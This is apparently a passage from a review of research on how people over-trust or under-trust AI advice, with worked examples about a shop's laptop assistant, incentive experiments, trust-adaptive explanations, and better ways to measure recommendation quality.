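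A change in *b* raises or lowers trust in every answer, while *w* determines how strongly trust responds to the score. People with the overconfident AI became more sceptical, as *b* fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, and more selective, as *w* rose from about 0.5 to 2.8. At first, they would have judged an answer scored 80% to be roughly 80% likely to be right, and one scored 60% to be roughly 70% likely. By the end, these estimates were about 88% and 32%.

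Practice helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones here because the score separated the two, whereas the errors in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues followed no learnable pattern. Conditions here also favored learning, since someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time and participants received immediate feedback. Even so, 44% of those with reversed scores had learned little or nothing by the end. A customer who buys one laptop every four years gets no such training, so a shop cannot count on customers learning to correct for its assistant's scores.

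People's confidence in their own answers also affects how they rely on AI. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants who had help calibrating their self-confidence more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This made their reliance more appropriate by some measures but not by others.

### Making people stop and think

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos introduced cognitive forcing functions to AI-assisted decisions. These design features interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by asking people for their own answer first or by hiding an explanation until they request it. In an experiment on nutrition choices, these features reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations immediately. However, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) that the published results combine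 several designs, so it is hard to tell whether explanations on request would work alone. These features also take effort to use and can lead people to reject good advice.

Kokje and colleagues tested two forms of friction on people judging whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer with the photographs or had to press a key to see it, which they did on 27% of trials. With advice on request, people did slightly worse when the AI was right and perhaps slightly better when it was wrong, and overall accuracy was about the same. They seem to have accepted less of the AI's advice without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

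In another experiment, 86 people judged some photographs with the AI's answer visible throughout. For other photographs, they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all decisions.

| Error | AI's answer always visible | AI's answer visible only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
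| Saw a wrong answer and accepted it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The second design gives people no prompt to reconsider when they make the same mistake as the AI. With those cases included, people ended up agreeing with 38% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 28% when its answer was always visible. The second design looks better on both counts if researchers consider only the advice that people saw. Its overall accuracy was also slightly, but not significantly, higher, because the AI was usually right and people rejected fewer of its right answers. A shopping assistant that comments only when it disagrees with the customer would also give no prompt to reconsider a mistake they share.

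### Incentives and the option of saying "I don't know"

Customers can also decide they don't know enough to choose, an option that most experiments on reliance leave out. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) included this option in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, although several stronger models answered most of them correctly.

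In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. The next three experiments also tested financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the fourth experiment, they saw a reminder of these rules with every question.

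| Fourth experiment | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people without AI answered about 32% of the questions wrong and would have lost about 3 cents over all six questions. People with AI answered about 76% wrong and would have lost about 36 cents. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as recommendations on shopping sites often do, people with money at stake declined to answer 7% of the questions, compared with 39% without AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

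Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who expected a chatbot to know about films had a reason to answer, even though the outcome was over-reliance.

Financial incentives led people to consult the AI on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3, and raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. Because the AI's advice was almost never right, the experiments cannot show whether incentives made people better at telling right advice from wrong or just made them avoid AI. If an assistant is usually right, the same caution could lead customers to miss good laptops.

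### An assistant that adapts to current trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to correct both excessive and insufficient trust in AI. In their experiments, graduates each answered 30 school science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 fictional patients. Participants followed a two-step workflow, and a simulated AI gave a confidence score with each of its answers. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

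The last rating determined what participants saw on the next problem. After a rating of 4 or lower, the AI's answer came with three or four sentences supporting it. After a 9 or 10, the answer came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong. After any rating in between, participants saw only the answer and its score.

The researchers set these limits after observing people without any intervention. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31%, and showing counter-arguments when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%. The sum of the two error rates also fell. Discrimination in percentage points is 100 minus that sum, so people got better at telling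 right recommendations from wrong ones, as well as changing how often they accepted them.

Another experiment used the LLM Llama 3.1 and had 30 people in each group. The figures below cover only disagreements that arose when trust was low or high.

| | Ordinary LLM | LLM that adapts to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56% | 42% |
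| Discrimination at low and high trust combined | 17 points | 32 points |
| Right final decisions | 58% | 68% |

Whether an intervention helped depended on when it was used. Doctors made worse decisions when every diagnosis came with a supporting explanation. High-trust participants did worse when an overconfident AI's every answer came with counter-arguments than when they saw none. A 10-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

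The explanations may have caused only part of the benefit. People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and the study did not test the wait on its own when trust was low. A few persistently distrustful people may also account for many of the low-trust decisions. When the researchers averaged results by person, most groups had fewer than ten people for either error rate.

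A commercial assistant would also have to know each customer's trust without asking after every recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from past interactions. One of their formulas updates an estimate that runs from −1 to 1:

new estimate = *r* × outcome + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how quickly old results lose weight. If *r* is 0.2 and the estimate starts at zero, two right answers raise it to 0.36 and a wrong one then lowers it to about 0.09. The best of the five methods correlated at 0.51 with the trust people reported. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged moments that are real and the share of real moments that get flagged. If both shares are equal, a score of 0.5 means half the flags are false and half the real moments are missed. The formula also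 depends on whether the AI was right, which a shop often doesn't know when the customer decides.

### Choosing products and planning trips with an LLM

Experiments on consumer tasks also show both benefits and over-reliance. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), participants researched and compared products with either an LLM-based tool or a traditional search engine. Those using the LLM worked faster, asked fewer but more complex questions and enjoyed the experience more. They chose about as accurately as the search engine users when the LLM's information was reliable, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

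In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting of potentially wrong information helped people spot errors and improved their decisions. Bo and colleagues found that highlighting uncertain words did not significantly improve discrimination, so the value of highlighting probably depends on the task and on how accurately it marks real errors. Few people had long experience with LLM search in 2023, so these effects may be larger or smaller for today's regular users.

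*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* included a task in which participants planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 20 checkable errors in the LLM's suggestions, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that aren't in the city. They measured over-reliance by counting the errors that remained in people's itineraries. In a one-minute period, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the text. People who kept fewer errors copied one to three times and sometimes edited the pasted text.

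The researchers suggest using patterns like these to intervene only when someone seems to be relying on the LLM too much. But a person who pastes a whole paragraph keeps its correct prices along with its wrong ones. The score counts only the errors a person keeps, so it doesn't distinguish poor judgement from a general readiness to accept text.

### Adapting to history or to behaviour

An assistant could select which customers to help based on their history, such as months of use, number of sessions and self-rated knowledge. It could instead use their behavior during a task, such as whether they check specifications or accept recommendations that later turn out to be wrong.

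Suppose the student has used the shop's assistant for 18 months, mostly to track orders, and says they know a lot about AI. An assistant that relies on this history would class the student as experienced and recommend a laptop without a warning. If the assistant looked at behaviour instead, it might find that the student recently bought a monitor it had recommended without opening the specifications, and that the recommendation had listed the wrong resolution. It could then suggest checking the laptop's battery life before buying.

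Past use of AI is a poor guide to which users need help. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, three groups that differed in how often they used AI all accepted 55 to 59% of right advice and 27 to 30% of wrong advice. Discrimination, the difference between these two rates, was 27 to 30 points in each group. It was 23 points among people who regularly used AI to check facts and 31 among those who had done so but not regularly. The samples were small, so the differences between groups could easily be due to chance, but the results give no reason to remove safeguards for frequent users.

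Behaviour is more relevant but hard to interpret. The student may have skipped the monitor's specifications because they had already seen it in a shop. Customers' responses to recommendations known to be wrong are more informative, but good assistants make few such errors. Suppose 30% of customers resemble user A, who accepts 90% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones, and the rest resemble user B, who accepts 60% and 20%. If a customer accepts one wrong recommendation, the chance that they resemble A rises from 30% to 63%. If they reject it, the chance falls to 10%. But accepting five right recommendations in a row also raises the chance from 30% to about 76%, so an assistant that tracked only acceptance would start to treat satisfied customers as careless.

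A more ambitious approach is to estimate whether the user or the AI is more likely to be right about each decision. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Who Should I Trust*, where participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They inferred rules from some of each participant's predictions and let the participant correct them. They then applied the rules to similar past cases to estimate the participant's chance of being right, and compared it with the AI's. In an experiment with 293 people, three ways of using this comparison led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. The method suits repeated decisions with known outcomes better than an occasional laptop purchase.

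Putting either type of customer in the wrong group can do harm. Suppose 1,000 customers, 300 like A and 700 like B, each receive one recommendation. A warning saves each A-type customer 8 euros on average by preventing bad purchases. It costs each B-type customer 1 euro in time and missed good advice, or 5 euros if it is more intrusive. Half the customers are new, and new customers are no more likely than others to resemble A. The behavioural system flags 150 customers of each type, which gives it an F1 score of 0.5.

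| Who gets the warning | Total benefit if it costs B-type customers 1 euro | Total benefit if it costs them 5 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,700 euros | −1,100 euros |
| New customers only | 850 euros | −550 euros |
| Customers flagged by behaviour | 1,050 euros | 450 euros |

The shop does best by showing the cheap warning to everyone, because each A-type customer who doesn't see it loses 8 euros. Adapting a measure to the customer becomes worthwhile when the measure is costly for people who don't need it. The cheap warning is worth showing to a customer if the chance that they resemble A exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. For the costly warning, that chance must exceed 5/13, or about 38%. A customer's history doesn't help in this example because it is unrelated to their type, but it could help if new customers were much more likely to resemble A.

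These calculations leave out privacy. A shop already knows when a customer opened an account, but monitoring behaviour requires much more data. The Copenhagen study used a browser extension to record mouse movements, scrolling, key presses, copying and pauses. A shop could use such records to give a useful warning to customers who rarely check recommendations, but it would also learn which customers are easiest to persuade to buy an overpriced laptop.

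Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using models of trust to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Their own method could be misused to manipulate customers. For the diagnosis task, they instructed GPT-4o to write a convincing case for each option, even if the model's own answer would be different. A shop that showed such a case only to sceptical customers would be using it as a sales technique. A safer assistant would show evidence on both sides, estimate trust only from behaviour during the current purchase, delete that data afterwards and let the customer turn the adaptation off.

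### Why acceptance is the wrong measure of success

Companies can easily count how often customers act on recommendations, and they profit when the number rises. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nkoom (2026) reports that people who used conversational search on the property site Redfin were 47% more likely to request a tour of a home. The search may have found better homes, been more persuasive, or attracted keener buyers. Nkoom proposes tracking both acceptance and, after a tour, how well the home matches the buyer's needs, and treating high acceptance combined with little attention to explanations as a warning sign. These measures are an improvement, but they don't show whether buyers would have rejected a bad recommendation. As in the earlier example of daily and occasional users, two groups can accept the same share of recommendations even if only one of them can tell good recommendations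 from bad ones.

A better test would give people shopping tasks with checkable answers. A task might be to find a laptop under 900 euros with 32 GB of memory and at least eight hours of battery life. The researchers would know which laptop in the catalogue best met the requirements. They would randomly mix right recommendations with wrong ones that fail one requirement. They would also randomly assign each participant to an assistant with or without the design measure. They would then report separately how often new and experienced users accepted right and wrong recommendations. The invented results below show why all four groups matter.

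| Users and assistant | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Acceptance overall | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, no warning | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| New, warning | 75% | 35% | 55% | 40 points |
| Experienced, no warning | 85% | 55% | 70% | 30 points |
| Experienced, warning | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |

The warning lowered overall acceptance by 15 points in both groups, but it made new users more selective and experienced users more reluctant to accept any recommendation. A company that tracked only overall acceptance would miss this difference.

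Researchers would need to separately record how long participants have used AI, how heavily they use it, how they score on an AI literacy test, and how much they know about laptops. They should ask only half the participants for a first choice, because asking can change how people treat advice. They should also count cases in which a participant and the assistant independently pick the same bad laptop, which the face-matching study missed because it covered only disagreements. To measure both rates efficiently, half of the recommendations would have to be wrong, so researchers would need a second round with a realistic error rate to see whether people still notice errors when they are rare.

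Such a test is feasible: about 230 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference between the warning's effects on new and experienced users. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 900. Both estimates assume that each person judges ten right and ten wrong recommendations, and that people's true discrimination has a standard deviation of 15 points.
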